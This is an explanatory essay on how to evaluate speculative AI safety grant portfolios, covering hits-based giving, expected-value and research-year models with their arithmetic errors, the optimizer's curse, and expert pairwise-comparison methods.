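# Evaluating speculative grant portfolios before and after the fact

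## Why speculative grants are hard to evaluate

A speculative grant is one that the funder expects will probably achieve little but could achieve a great deal. The usual defence of a failed grant is that the funder's whole portfolio of such grants will succeed. That success depends on hits, which are grants whose results account for much of the portfolio's total value. Most funders of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, make grants on this basis.

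The phrase "hits-based giving" comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay *Hits-based giving*, written for Open Philanthropy. The organization, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Karnofsky compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with another $1 million grant that had a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both grants have the same expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. Open Philanthropy therefore said it was open to funding work "more than 90% likely to fail", provided the expected value was high enough.

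Karnofsky's historical evidence was a handful of famous successes. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which popular accounts credit with saving over a billion people from starvation, and Katharine McCormick paid for early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky acknowledges in a footnote to the essay that these examples may suffer from survivorship bias, because nobody knows how many projects failed for each one that succeeded. The examples therefore show that philanthropic hits exist, but not how often they occur.

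### Three questions about one grant

Someone who asks whether a grant was a good one may have any of three questions in mind.

- **Decision:** was the grant a good bet, given what the funder knew or could have found out at the time?
- **Results:** did the work produce anything of value?
- **Counterfactual:** would the same results have come without the grant?

A good funding decision can have a poor result, and a bad one can have a good result. Karnofsky's riskier grant fails nine times in ten, but failure doesn't make it a worse decision. Psychologists call judging a decision by its outcome "outcome bias". Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the 2016 essay, lists several bets that have not succeeded. After COVID-19, the organisation supported advocacy for stronger pandemic preparedness, but most of the proposed public money was never authorised. That poor result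 doesn't establish whether funding the advocacy was a mistake.

Good results can be just as uninformative about what would have happened without the grant. In 2017 Open Philanthropy made the first of several large grants to David Baker's protein design lab at the University of Washington, and Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. Coefficient Giving counts this among its hits, but also says that Baker was already a leader in the field, though he struggled to get sustained funding from traditional sources for work with machine learning. The prize shows that the research was excellent, but how much credit the grant deserves depends on how much of that research would have happened anyway, perhaps two years later and with a smaller team.

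### A few grants carry most of the value

Economists call a distribution heavy-tailed when a few cases make up most of the total. Venture capital is a well-measured example. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) describe the chances of success for new firms as "low, extremely skewed, and unknowable until an investment is made". According to the paper's figures, as reported in a Thought Economics article of the same title, about 55% of startups that received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss, while the roughly 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced over half of the gross return. Research follows a similar pattern, according to the studies reviewed in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024), and major breakthroughs and highly productive outcomes are rare.

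The heavy tail in AI safety grants is more expected than measured. In August 2026, EA Funds, which runs several donor-supported funds, launched the Transformative AI Fund to succeed the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made mostly small grants to reduce catastrophic risk. EA Funds told donors to expect "no or modest returns" from most grants and an occasional big success that would make up for the rest.

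Investors eventually learn which of their bets produced very large returns. Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, as Kerr and colleagues recount, and when Sequoia sold its stake in 2005, the sale price showed what the investment had been worth. Grants have no sale price, so an evaluator has to decide what counts as a hit and then count the hits. *How many hits does hits based giving get*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a study of roughly this kind.

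Suppose the counting went perfectly. It would still say surprisingly little about the funder. Take two funders who make 50 grants each. Every grant by the stronger funder has a 2% chance of being a hit, and every grant by the weaker funder has a 1% chance, so one of them picks twice as well as the other. If the grants succeed or fail independently, the chance of no hits at all is

- stronger funder: 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%
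- weaker funder: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

The weaker funder has a 61% chance of making 50 grants with no hits, and the stronger funder has a 36% chance. A record with no hits therefore favours the weaker funder by only about 1.7 to 1, and an observer who began with even odds should still give a 38% chance that the record belongs to the stronger funder. Exactly one hit favours the stronger funder by only 1.2 to 1, since the stronger funder gets that result 37% of the time and the weaker 31%. Two or more hits would be better evidence, at about 3 to 1, but even the stronger funder gets that many only about a quarter of the time.

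Evidence about a funder's skill builds up slowly as it makes more grants. The stronger funder would have to make about 590 grants before it could expect its record to favour it by ten to one (averaging the evidence on a logarithmic scale). The LTFF made a little over 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, so collecting evidence that strong would have taken most of the fund's life. By then it may be too late to use the evidence. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund's managers preferred ending it to handing over its name, mainly because its track record reflected the judgement of particular people. The figure of 590 is also optimistic, because it assumes that grants succeed or fail independently. Grants that all rest on one theory of how AI will develop will tend to fail together, so fifty of them may provide only as much evidence as five independent grants.

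A long list of successes from a big public funder is little evidence of skill in choosing, even when the successes are real, because the funder backs so many topics that it is bound to have backed the winners. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) compared the topics that eight research funders had already backed with all candidate topics, of which 20.2% later succeeded. The success rate was 20.8% for topics already funded by the US National Institutes of Health (21.5% under another way of dating the grants) and 27.0% for those funded by the European Commission. Only the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative exceeded one and a half times the base rate, with 34.8%, but its sample was small and one "success" was a topic name that matched a county.

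### Delay, missing comparisons and an invisible goal

Results also take years. Seven years passed between the first grant to Baker's lab and the Nobel Prize, and that work had an unusually clear endpoint. Coefficient Giving's funding for gene drives, a genetic technology intended to combat malaria, has advanced the science but not yet saved lives, and it is too early to know whether it will. Funders will make several more years of grants before they learn whether the earlier ones succeeded.

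A grant's counterfactual value is harder to evaluate, because waiting doesn't reveal it. It is the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it, and estimating the latter means guessing what other people would have done. If there was a 70% chance that another funder would have paid for the same project on the same terms, there was only a 30% chance that the project depended on the grant, though any good the other funder did with the money it kept also counts toward the grant's value. The chance that another funder would step in also changes over time. The LTFF's managers note that few others made grants in AI safety when the fund started in 2017. Several high-volume programmes now fund the same kinds of applicant, so an identical grant was more likely to be decisive in 2017 than it is now.

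When several funders support the same project, adding up their counterfactual claims can overstate or understate what a field has achieved. Suppose a project worth 100 units had two funders and would have collapsed if either had not contributed. Each can truthfully claim a counterfactual value of 100, so the claims add up to twice the project's value. If either funder alone would have been enough, each has a counterfactual value of zero, although the project is still worth 100.

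Speculative grants can also have goals that are hard to measure. Malaria deaths can be counted, but nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe, which AI safety funders want to lower. Suppose that a decade of grants cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 9%, which would be an enormous achievement. The chance of a safe outcome would rise only from 90% to 91%, so a safe outcome would favour the view that the grants worked by just 1.01 to 1. A catastrophe would also be weak evidence, favouring the opposite view by 1.1 to 1. It can even be unclear whether a grant helps or harms. Coefficient Giving says that nearly all ambitious grants carry some chance of a negative outcome. A safety grant could, for example, end up speeding the development of dangerous systems.

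Donors respond to this by delegating. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, a page for prospective donors, favours pooled funds run by specialist grantmakers for work on global catastrophic risks, partly because "impact is hard to measure" there. This advice is sensible if the specialists choose well, but donors can't easily check that when impact is hard to measure.

### The money at stake

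In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025, while shortening its grant investigations. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, so its largest grants have the fewest results to evaluate so far. These grants are also few in number, and a portfolio that puts much of its money into them gives an evaluator fewer outcomes to learn from.

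Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for the rest of the field as of 1 November 2026. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the organisation's own because it counts every grant in two of the organisation's public grant lists.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409M | $1B |
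| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with its own funds | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | UK foundation pooling money from over a dozen donors | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Funded by Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35M | $64M |
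| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several funders, begun in 2026 | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation making fast, small grants | about $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin fund backed by the investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about $10M |
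| Manifund | Open platform where regrantors give from budgets of their own | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the LTFF | $1.2M (as LTFF) | $4M |

The rows add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice because several of these funders give through one another. Coefficient Giving accounts for over half of the total in each year, so any evaluation of AI safety philanthropy depends largely on how that organisation's grants are judged.

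Far more money may be coming. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since listed its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Only part of that money will go to AI safety, and it could shrink as fast as it grew. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are already heavily exposed to the value of AI companies.

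### The methods available

The table lists methods that funders and researchers have tried on portfolios like these, with the question each one mainly addresses. Comparing grantees with narrowly rejected applicants comes closest to showing what would have happened without the grant. The other methods mostly estimate this or do not address it.

| Method | When people use it | Question it addresses |
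|---|---|---|
| Expected-value models | Before the grant, sometimes revised later | Decision |
| Expert comparisons of one grant's worth with another's | Before or after | Decision, results |
| Recorded forecasts | Made before, scored after | Decision |
| Audits of the reasoning behind a grant | Before or after | Decision |
| Early signs of research impact, such as citations | During the work and soon after | Results |
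| Comparison with narrowly rejected applicants | Years after | Results, counterfactual |
| Funders' retrospectives of their own grants | Years after | Results, sometimes counterfactual |
| Retroactive funding (payment for finished work) | After | Results |
| Outside review and criticism | At any time | Decision, results |

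## Expected-value models of single grants and whole portfolios

Before making a speculative grant, a funder can try to calculate its expected value. The simplest way is a Fermi estimate, which breaks an unfamiliar quantity into parts that are easier to guess. For a grant meant to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, the parts might be the probability that dangerous AI arrives while the work is still relevant, the probability that the grantee can then influence the people building it, and how much that influence would lower the probability of a catastrophe. Multiplying them gives the expected reduction in risk. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, or the product will be wrong.

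A Monte Carlo model keeps the chain but replaces each single guess with a distribution of possible values. A computer draws one value at random for each factor, multiplies the draws together, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the products is the expected value, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

The two kinds of model can give very different answers because a typical value can be far from the average. Suppose a chain has two independent factors, and each is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The median of each factor is 1%, so someone who enters the middle value for both gets 1% × 1% = 0.01%. The mean of each factor is 3.7%, so the expected value of the product is 3.7% × 3.7% ≈ 0.14%, nearly fourteen times the result from the medians. About four fifths of that expected value comes from the one case in nine where both factors are 10%.

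When factors are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so it can be calculated by hand. Sampling is more useful for showing the spread and for handling factors that tend to be high or low together.

### An estimate for GovAI

Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, tried both kinds of model to estimate how much the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) lowers existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. GovAI was part of Oxford University when Open Philanthropy gave it $429,770 in 2018.

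The quick version was a chain of single guesses. Sempere put a 12% chance on someone building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) before 2030. If that happened, there was a 30% chance that it would happen in Britain, and then a 90% chance that the builder would be DeepMind. In that case GovAI's efforts would raise the chance of things going well from 50% to 55%. The product is

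0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162

which is 0.162%, or 16.2 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The post gives 8.1. That is exactly half, and it is what comes out if the 50% starting chance goes into the multiplication as well. It doesn't belong there, because the 5 points are already the difference between 55% and 50%.

Sempere then replaced the guesses with ranges. The software treats each range as the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. Sempere's code cuts off probabilities above 100%. The medians and means below are calculated from those ranges.

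| Factor | Single guess | Range | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| In Britain, if so | 30% | 10% to 50% | 22.4% | 25.1% |
| By DeepMind, if so | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89.4% | 89.0% |
| GovAI's improvement to the odds | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 1 point | 2.6 points |
| **Product** | **16.2 basis points** | | **1.1 basis points** | **5.2 basis points** |

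The expected value is about 5.2 basis points. The post reports 52, which looks like a misplaced decimal point, and a few paragraphs later uses 72, which the stated inputs don't explain. Sempere thought that switching from single guesses to ranges had raised the estimate about sixfold, and attributed this to the usual imprecision of such estimates. With the arithmetic corrected, the switch lowers the estimate by two thirds, mainly because Sempere reconsidered GovAI's influence while entering the ranges, as a note in the code records, and lowered the middle value from 5 points to 1.

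The products run from roughly 0.06 to 21 basis points (again the middle 90%). The guess about GovAI's influence accounts for about 60% of that spread, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the date of AGI accounts for another third. The question about DeepMind contributes almost nothing, so an evaluator would learn very little about the grant by researching it for a month. Sempere based the guess about GovAI's influence mostly on the fact that Allan Dafoe of GovAI had become DeepMind's head of long-term strategy and governance.

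None of these errors changes the verdict. Sempere borrowed an estimate that donors should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, which made GovAI's work worth $7.2 billion to $72 billion. At 5.2 basis points it would be worth $520 million to $5.2 billion, and GovAI still looks like an outstanding grant. Surviving a tenfold mistake is weak evidence that the verdict is robust, because even a tiny effect would justify the grant. At $100 million per basis point, and with Sempere's single guesses for the other factors, $429,770 is well spent if GovAI improves the odds by just 0.0013 percentage points. Nobody can tell an effect of that size from zero, or from a small harmful one, and Sempere's range includes no harmful effects.

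### Counting research years instead

Evaluators can avoid guessing at a grant's effect on existential risk by measuring a more direct result. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organisation, commissioned models that estimate how much research a grant produces. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies them to programmes that try to turn students into safety researchers.

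The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). Other work counts for more or less. A professor's hour is worth ten of a scientist's, for example, and an engineer's or PhD student's is worth a tenth. For each participant, the model adds up the research over the next 60 years:

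QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · k(t) dt

Here s is the weight for the type of researcher and a is ability. Inside the integral, h is the share of a full working year spent on research, r is the relevance of the topic, p is productivity compared with the person's peak, d is the discount for work done later, and k is the chance that the person is still in AI. The programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

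A toy programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Their research careers would run from year 2 to year 60, and the programme would shift their work from topics with no relevance to safety to adversarial robustness. Without discounting and the other refinements, the programme produces an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 11.6 in total. That is 58 QARYs per million dollars.

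CAIS scored four programmes in QARYs per million dollars, adding the refinements in stages. The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day programme, with scholarships, for selected high school students. MLSS was CAIS's own summer course for undergraduates, since discontinued. The other two were a student group at a top university, a composite of real groups, and stipends for undergraduates doing safety research.

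| Programme | Cost | Costs and student numbers only | Adding career prospects | Adding ability and topic | Final score, adding productivity, dropout and discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

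For comparison, CAIS gave a figure of 170 for paying a talented scientist to study trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model) for a year, and 35 for supporting a PhD student on the same topic for five years.

The stipends' score rises by a factor of 32 between the first stage and the third, then falls by a factor of about 50 in the last. Swings of that size matter more because most of the inputs were estimates rather than measurements. CAIS staff and outside practitioners supplied them, in many cases after "a short moment of thought", and the modellers then adjusted them for consistency. The organisers of Atlas were too busy to discuss their inputs, so CAIS tended to choose optimistic values.

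The relevance weights are the most contentious input. CAIS rated trojans research as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, used weights of up to 100 in its sensitivity tests, and concedes that two plausible views about relevance could produce results that differ by a factor of a thousand. The discount rate also matters. CAIS counted research as worth 20% less for each year of delay, arguing that early entrants to a young field have an outsized effect on it. At that rate, work done ten years from now counts for 11% as much as the same work done today, and at the 30% rate that CAIS also found plausible, it counts for under 3%. Someone who thinks the most useful safety work has to wait for more advanced AI would want a negative rate.

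Changing the discount rate affects all the programmes in much the same way, so the ranking changes less than the scores. The student group is an exception because it includes PhD students who start research soon. It ranks first at very high discount rates and ties for last at very low ones. An advantage of building models on a common template is that the errors they share mostly cancel when comparing two programmes.

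Readers found problems that don't cancel. One asked how a single year of a scientist's time could count as 84 research years. The explanation was that CAIS had assumed a scientist ten times as able as the average, working on a topic ten times as relevant as the standard one, and that discounting and productivity reduced the resulting 100 to 84. Another reader searched the published code for the tenfold ability and found every ability parameter set to one. With a scientist of average ability, the score for simply paying a researcher drops from 170 to 17, below even the summer course's 19.

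CAIS also applied the framework to events for professionals. A social at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, scored 29,000 QARYs per million dollars, 85 times the score of the best student programme. A reader working through the code calculated that the score for this $5,200 event amounted to about half a research year per attendee.

### A calculator with a wrong input

These models have become easier to produce. Hazem (2026) built one with the help of an AI model while a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, and presented it in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* Hazem's model expresses the value of one more early-career safety researcher as an equivalent amount of donations to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator focused mainly on global health.

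The calculation starts with a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe. Each doubling of the field's cumulative research lowers that risk by 5% of its value. A new graduate adds 1.7 quality-adjusted years to a total of about 15,000, and there is a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job. About 90 billion present and future people are at stake, after allowing for other causes of extinction. Hazem concluded that the career does as much good as giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. The 5% tractability figure came from a forum comment, and Hazem described the 30% as a judgement call.

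Hazem attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record. Nearly six weeks after publication, a member pointed out that the group's published estimate was 25%, 33 times higher. Since the result scales with this input, the correct figure would have raised the answer to roughly $170 million a year. Hazem had used the AI model to find sources without checking this number, and added a warning that other numbers were probably wrong too. At least one other input looks inconsistent, since Hazem gives tractability as 5% in the article and 7% in a reply below it. The Samotsvety member thought the remaining inputs were reasonable and regarded the original answer as a cautious lower estimate.

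Other commenters objected that the calculator, like Sempere's chain, assumed that safety work helps, a problem that better sources could not fix. Michael Dickens argued that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thought that the whole difficulty was getting the sign of the effect right. Hazem suggested assuming a 90% chance that each doubling of research lowers risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by 10%. The net reduction would be 0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 10% = 8%, so the result would change very little. But at 60–40 the net reduction is 2%, and at 50–50 it is zero. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, includes the possibility of harm in a model that compares causes. Its default assumptions for a small AI safety project are a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an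 effect, a 70% chance that it is good.

### From single grants to a portfolio

If a funder makes 50 grants, the portfolio's expected value is the sum of the 50 grants' expected values, provided that one grant's success doesn't change what another is worth. This holds even if the grants tend to succeed together, although that tendency does affect the range of likely outcomes.

The stronger of the two funders compared earlier made 50 independent grants, each with a 2% chance of being a hit, and had a 36% chance of no hits. Now suppose that all 50 grants rest on one theory of how AI will develop, which has a 20% chance of being right. If the theory is right, each grant has a 10% chance of being a hit, and if it is wrong, none can be. Each grant still has a 2% chance overall, and the funder can still expect one hit on average, but the chance of no hits rises to 80%.

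Statisticians summarise this with an effective number of independent grants. For n grants with equal variance, where any two have correlation ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the example ρ is about 0.08, so 50 grants are as diversified as ten independent ones. At ρ = 0.2, 50 grants are less diversified than five independent ones, and adding more grants of the same kind can never raise the equivalent number of independent grants above 1/ρ, which is five.

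Such dependence is easy to see in chains like the one for GovAI. In Sempere's version, GovAI's work matters only if DeepMind builds AGI in Britain before 2030, which has a probability of 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 ≈ 3.2%. Ten more grants aimed at the same situation would all be worthless about 97% of the time. A Monte Carlo model of the whole portfolio therefore has to draw each shared factor once per run and use that draw for every grant. Simulating each grant separately and adding up the results gives the right average but makes the portfolio look much safer than it is.

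A funder that cares only about expected value might reasonably not mind the risk of all its grants failing together, but it still needs to account for overlap, which is common among grants that succeed together. If two grants pay for rival solutions to the same problem, the second success may add little, so the pair is worth less than the sum of their separate values. Conversely, two projects may achieve something only in combination. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* lists interactions between programmes and threshold effects among the things its models leave out.

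Value per dollar also falls as budgets grow, because a competent funder makes its best grants first. Modellers often assume that each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value, and Hazem's calculator uses roughly this rule. Total value is then k × ln(B) for a budget B and a constant k, so the next dollar adds about k/B, and doubling the budget halves what the next dollar achieves. Manifund estimates that yearly spending on AI safety more than triples between 2025 and 2026. If the rule held for that spending, an extra dollar in 2026 would achieve about 31% of what it achieved in 2025.

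For the same reason, a score per million dollars applies only near the budget that produced it. Increasing the budget of a conference social from $5,200 to $5 million shouldn't be expected to produce a thousand times the benefit. Similarly, the undergraduate stipends scored 340 on a budget of $50,000, but $9 million of stipends wouldn't necessarily keep that score against the Atlas Fellowship's 4.7.

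The value of an extra dollar also depends on who gives it. Coefficient Giving says it can typically offer new donors AI safety grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety spending of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. One reason it gives is that some areas and organisations are a poor fit for Good Ventures' money. The figure comes from a fundraising appeal, but the reasoning is sound, because a grant that one funder can't easily make may be especially cost-effective for another.

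### Why the best-looking grants disappoint

When funders use these models to choose between grants, the selection itself introduces an error. Even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, the highest estimate in a list is probably too high. Grants picked from the top of the list will therefore do worse, on average, than estimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

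The simplest case is three options of equal value. If the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will on average be 0.85 too high. With 30 options it will be about 2 too high, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. This expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They acknowledged an error in their simulation in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, compared with 0.05.

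The remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, which is what the evaluator would expect of such a grant before seeing the estimate. Suppose grants of this type have an average value of m, their true values vary with standard deviation τ, and the errors in the estimates have standard deviation σ. If both follow bell curves, the corrected value for an estimate V is

m + α(V − m), where α = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

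A noisier estimate has a smaller α, which moves the corrected value closer to the average. Suppose m = 100 and τ = 50, in any unit. A funder estimates that a familiar kind of grant is worth 200, with σ = 25, and that a speculative one is worth 400, with σ = 100. For the familiar grant, α is 0.8 and the corrected value is 180. For the speculative grant, α is 0.2 and the corrected value is 160, so it is the worse choice even though its original estimate was twice as high.

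Poor estimates also lead the funder to choose grants with lower true value. If it picks the best-looking of 30 grants using estimates as noisy as the one for the speculative grant, it will on average expect a value of 328 and get 146. With estimates as good as the one for the familiar grant, it will on average expect 214 and get 191. A sensible funder would therefore focus its checking mostly on the grants at the top of its list, because those are the most likely to have been ranked too high by mistake.

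If all the estimates are equally noisy and have the same prior, the correction leaves their order unchanged and only makes the funder's expectations more realistic. *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise finds that, for randomised experiments, the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective.

The hard part is choosing the prior. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) tested priors with the wrong average. Setting the average at zero works well when true effects are small, but as they grow, the corrected estimates get worse and the uncorrected ones improve. For speculative grants, the assumed spread of true values can matter even more. Suppose a model puts a grant at 1,000 times the value of a typical one, and such models are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The same formula, applied to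 logarithms, reduces the 1,000 to about 4 if true values typically differ by a factor of about three, and to about 32 if they typically differ by a factor of ten.

A funder that believes in rare, enormous hits should discount an extravagant estimate much less than one that doesn't, and the two can disagree without either making a mathematical error. Nobody has measured the spread of true values for AI safety grants. Correcting the estimates removes a predictable bias when the prior is roughly right, but it can't supply the prior. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* went too far in complaining that the corrected estimates are simply a new set of estimates, open to the same doubts.

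### Whether to build such models at all

Holden Karnofsky, who later made the case for hits-based giving, was an early critic of explicit models. At GiveWell in 2011, he argued that expected values built from rough guesses need a large adjustment towards a prior. He said that people can rarely make this adjustment with a formula, and that those who try usually adjust far too little. He later recommended looking at a decision from several perspectives and limiting the weight of each, because when guesses are multiplied together, one extreme number can determine the result. The guess about GovAI's influence is a good example of such a number.

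Explicit models can also lead a funder to favour whatever the models count. QARYs measure only technical research, so a funder that ranked its grants by them would give GovAI no credit for influencing DeepMind's strategy. The models also take time to prepare. Sempere had an unusually clear account of how GovAI hoped to have an effect, and doubted that producing such an account for every small grant would be worth the time, though reusable templates might help.

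The usual reply is that a funder without a model makes the same guesses without writing them down. Sempere favoured explicit chains for important decisions because other people can see and challenge the parts. The errors described above support this. Anyone with a calculator can check the GovAI product, a Samotsvety member could correct Hazem because the wrong number had the group's name on it, and CAIS's readers could search for the tenfold ability because the code was public. A grantmaker's feeling that GovAI is a great bet can't be checked this way, and the optimizer's curse applies to rankings made by gut feeling as well as by spreadsheet.

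The reply is persuasive about disagreements but much less so about the final number. Two people who differ over GovAI can use the chain to discover that they agree about DeepMind and disagree about Dafoe's influence, but neither should treat 5.2 basis points as a measurement. Publishing the assumptions helps only if somebody reads them carefully.

Some of the guesses in these models can later be checked against outcomes. GiveWell re-estimates the effects of past grants with newer data. CAIS's models include the chances that students on each programme will pursue safety research seriously and get into leading PhD programmes. Most undergraduates of 2023 have now finished their degrees, so CAIS could compare those guesses with what the students did. Other guesses cannot be checked this way, such as how much more relevant trojans research is than adversarial robustness.

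## Expert comparisons of grants that share no common unit

Evaluators can also ask experts how many times better one grant is than another. For example, a policy seminar series and a fellowship for PhD students have no common unit of output. An expert who couldn't say how much either one lowers the risk of catastrophe may still be willing to say that the fellowship did about five times as much good. With enough of these comparisons, an evaluator can put every grant on one scale.

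### Turning ratios into a scale

Suppose an expert values a grant to a research institute at 10 times a grant to a fellowship, the fellowship grant at 20 times a grant to a seminar series, and the institute grant at 25 times the seminar grant. These valuations conflict, because the first two imply that the institute grant is worth 10 × 20 = 200 times the seminar grant.

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Sempere resolves such conflicts by averaging. One reference item gets a value of 1. For any other item, Sempere finds every chain of comparisons that runs steadily down (or steadily up) to the reference, multiplies the ratios along each chain, and takes the geometric mean of the products. With the seminars as the reference, the institute has two chains, with products of 200 and 25, so its value is √(200 × 25) ≈ 71. The fellowship has one chain,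 with a product of 20, so its value is 20.

The result depends on which grant is the reference. If the fellowship is the reference instead, the only steadily falling chain of comparisons from the institute to the fellowship is the direct comparison between them. The calculation then leaves out the expert's answer of 25, and the institute comes out at 200 times the seminars.

Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, avoids this with a regression. Moss treats each stated ratio as the true ratio multiplied by a random error, which becomes a sum when one takes logarithms:

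log(stated ratio of i to j) = βᵢ − βⱼ + error

Here βᵢ is the logarithm of item i's value. The regression finds the values that minimize the sum of squared errors. In the example, the answers conflict by a factor of eight, and the regression spreads this evenly by moving each answer by a factor of two.

| Comparison | Expert's answer | Averaging chains (seminars as reference) | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
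| Institute to fellowship | 10 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Fellowship to seminars | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Institute to seminars | 25 | 71 | 50 |

The regression gives the same ratios whichever item has the value 1. It only needs a chain of comparisons between any two items. The typical size of the errors also measures how inconsistent the expert was.

### Six researchers and fifteen documents

In March 2022 Sempere tried this with six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Each spent an hour or two comparing 15 documents, which ranged from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum to *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Claude Shannon's founding text of information theory. An app showed them two documents at a time, and they estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. The app picked the pairs with a sorting algorithm that rules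 out circular preferences, so each participant's ranking was consistent even if their ratios conflicted.

The six orderings were similar. Moss calculated an agreement score of 0.70 from the fitted values, where 1 is perfect agreement, and found it impressive. Scores for individual pairs of researchers ranged from 0.40 to 0.91. But such scores rise when the items differ enormously, and almost anyone would rank Shannon's work above a forum comment. Experts helping a funder choose between two similar fellowships would probably agree less.

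The researchers disagreed much more about the size of the differences. Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, which put the best document at about 130,000 times the value of the worst. Gavin Leech's spanned 12.6, a factor of about four trillion. The average span was 7.6. Some of Leech's range comes from the method of combining answers, since Moss's regression on the same data gives only about nine orders of magnitude.

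Multiplying a few large ratios easily produces ranges like these. One commenter argued that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had 100,000 times as many readers as a wiki stub on the list, concerned an issue 1,000 times as important and made 1,000 times as many new points, for a total difference of 11 orders of magnitude. Another cited an argument that charities within one field usually differ by less than a factor of five.

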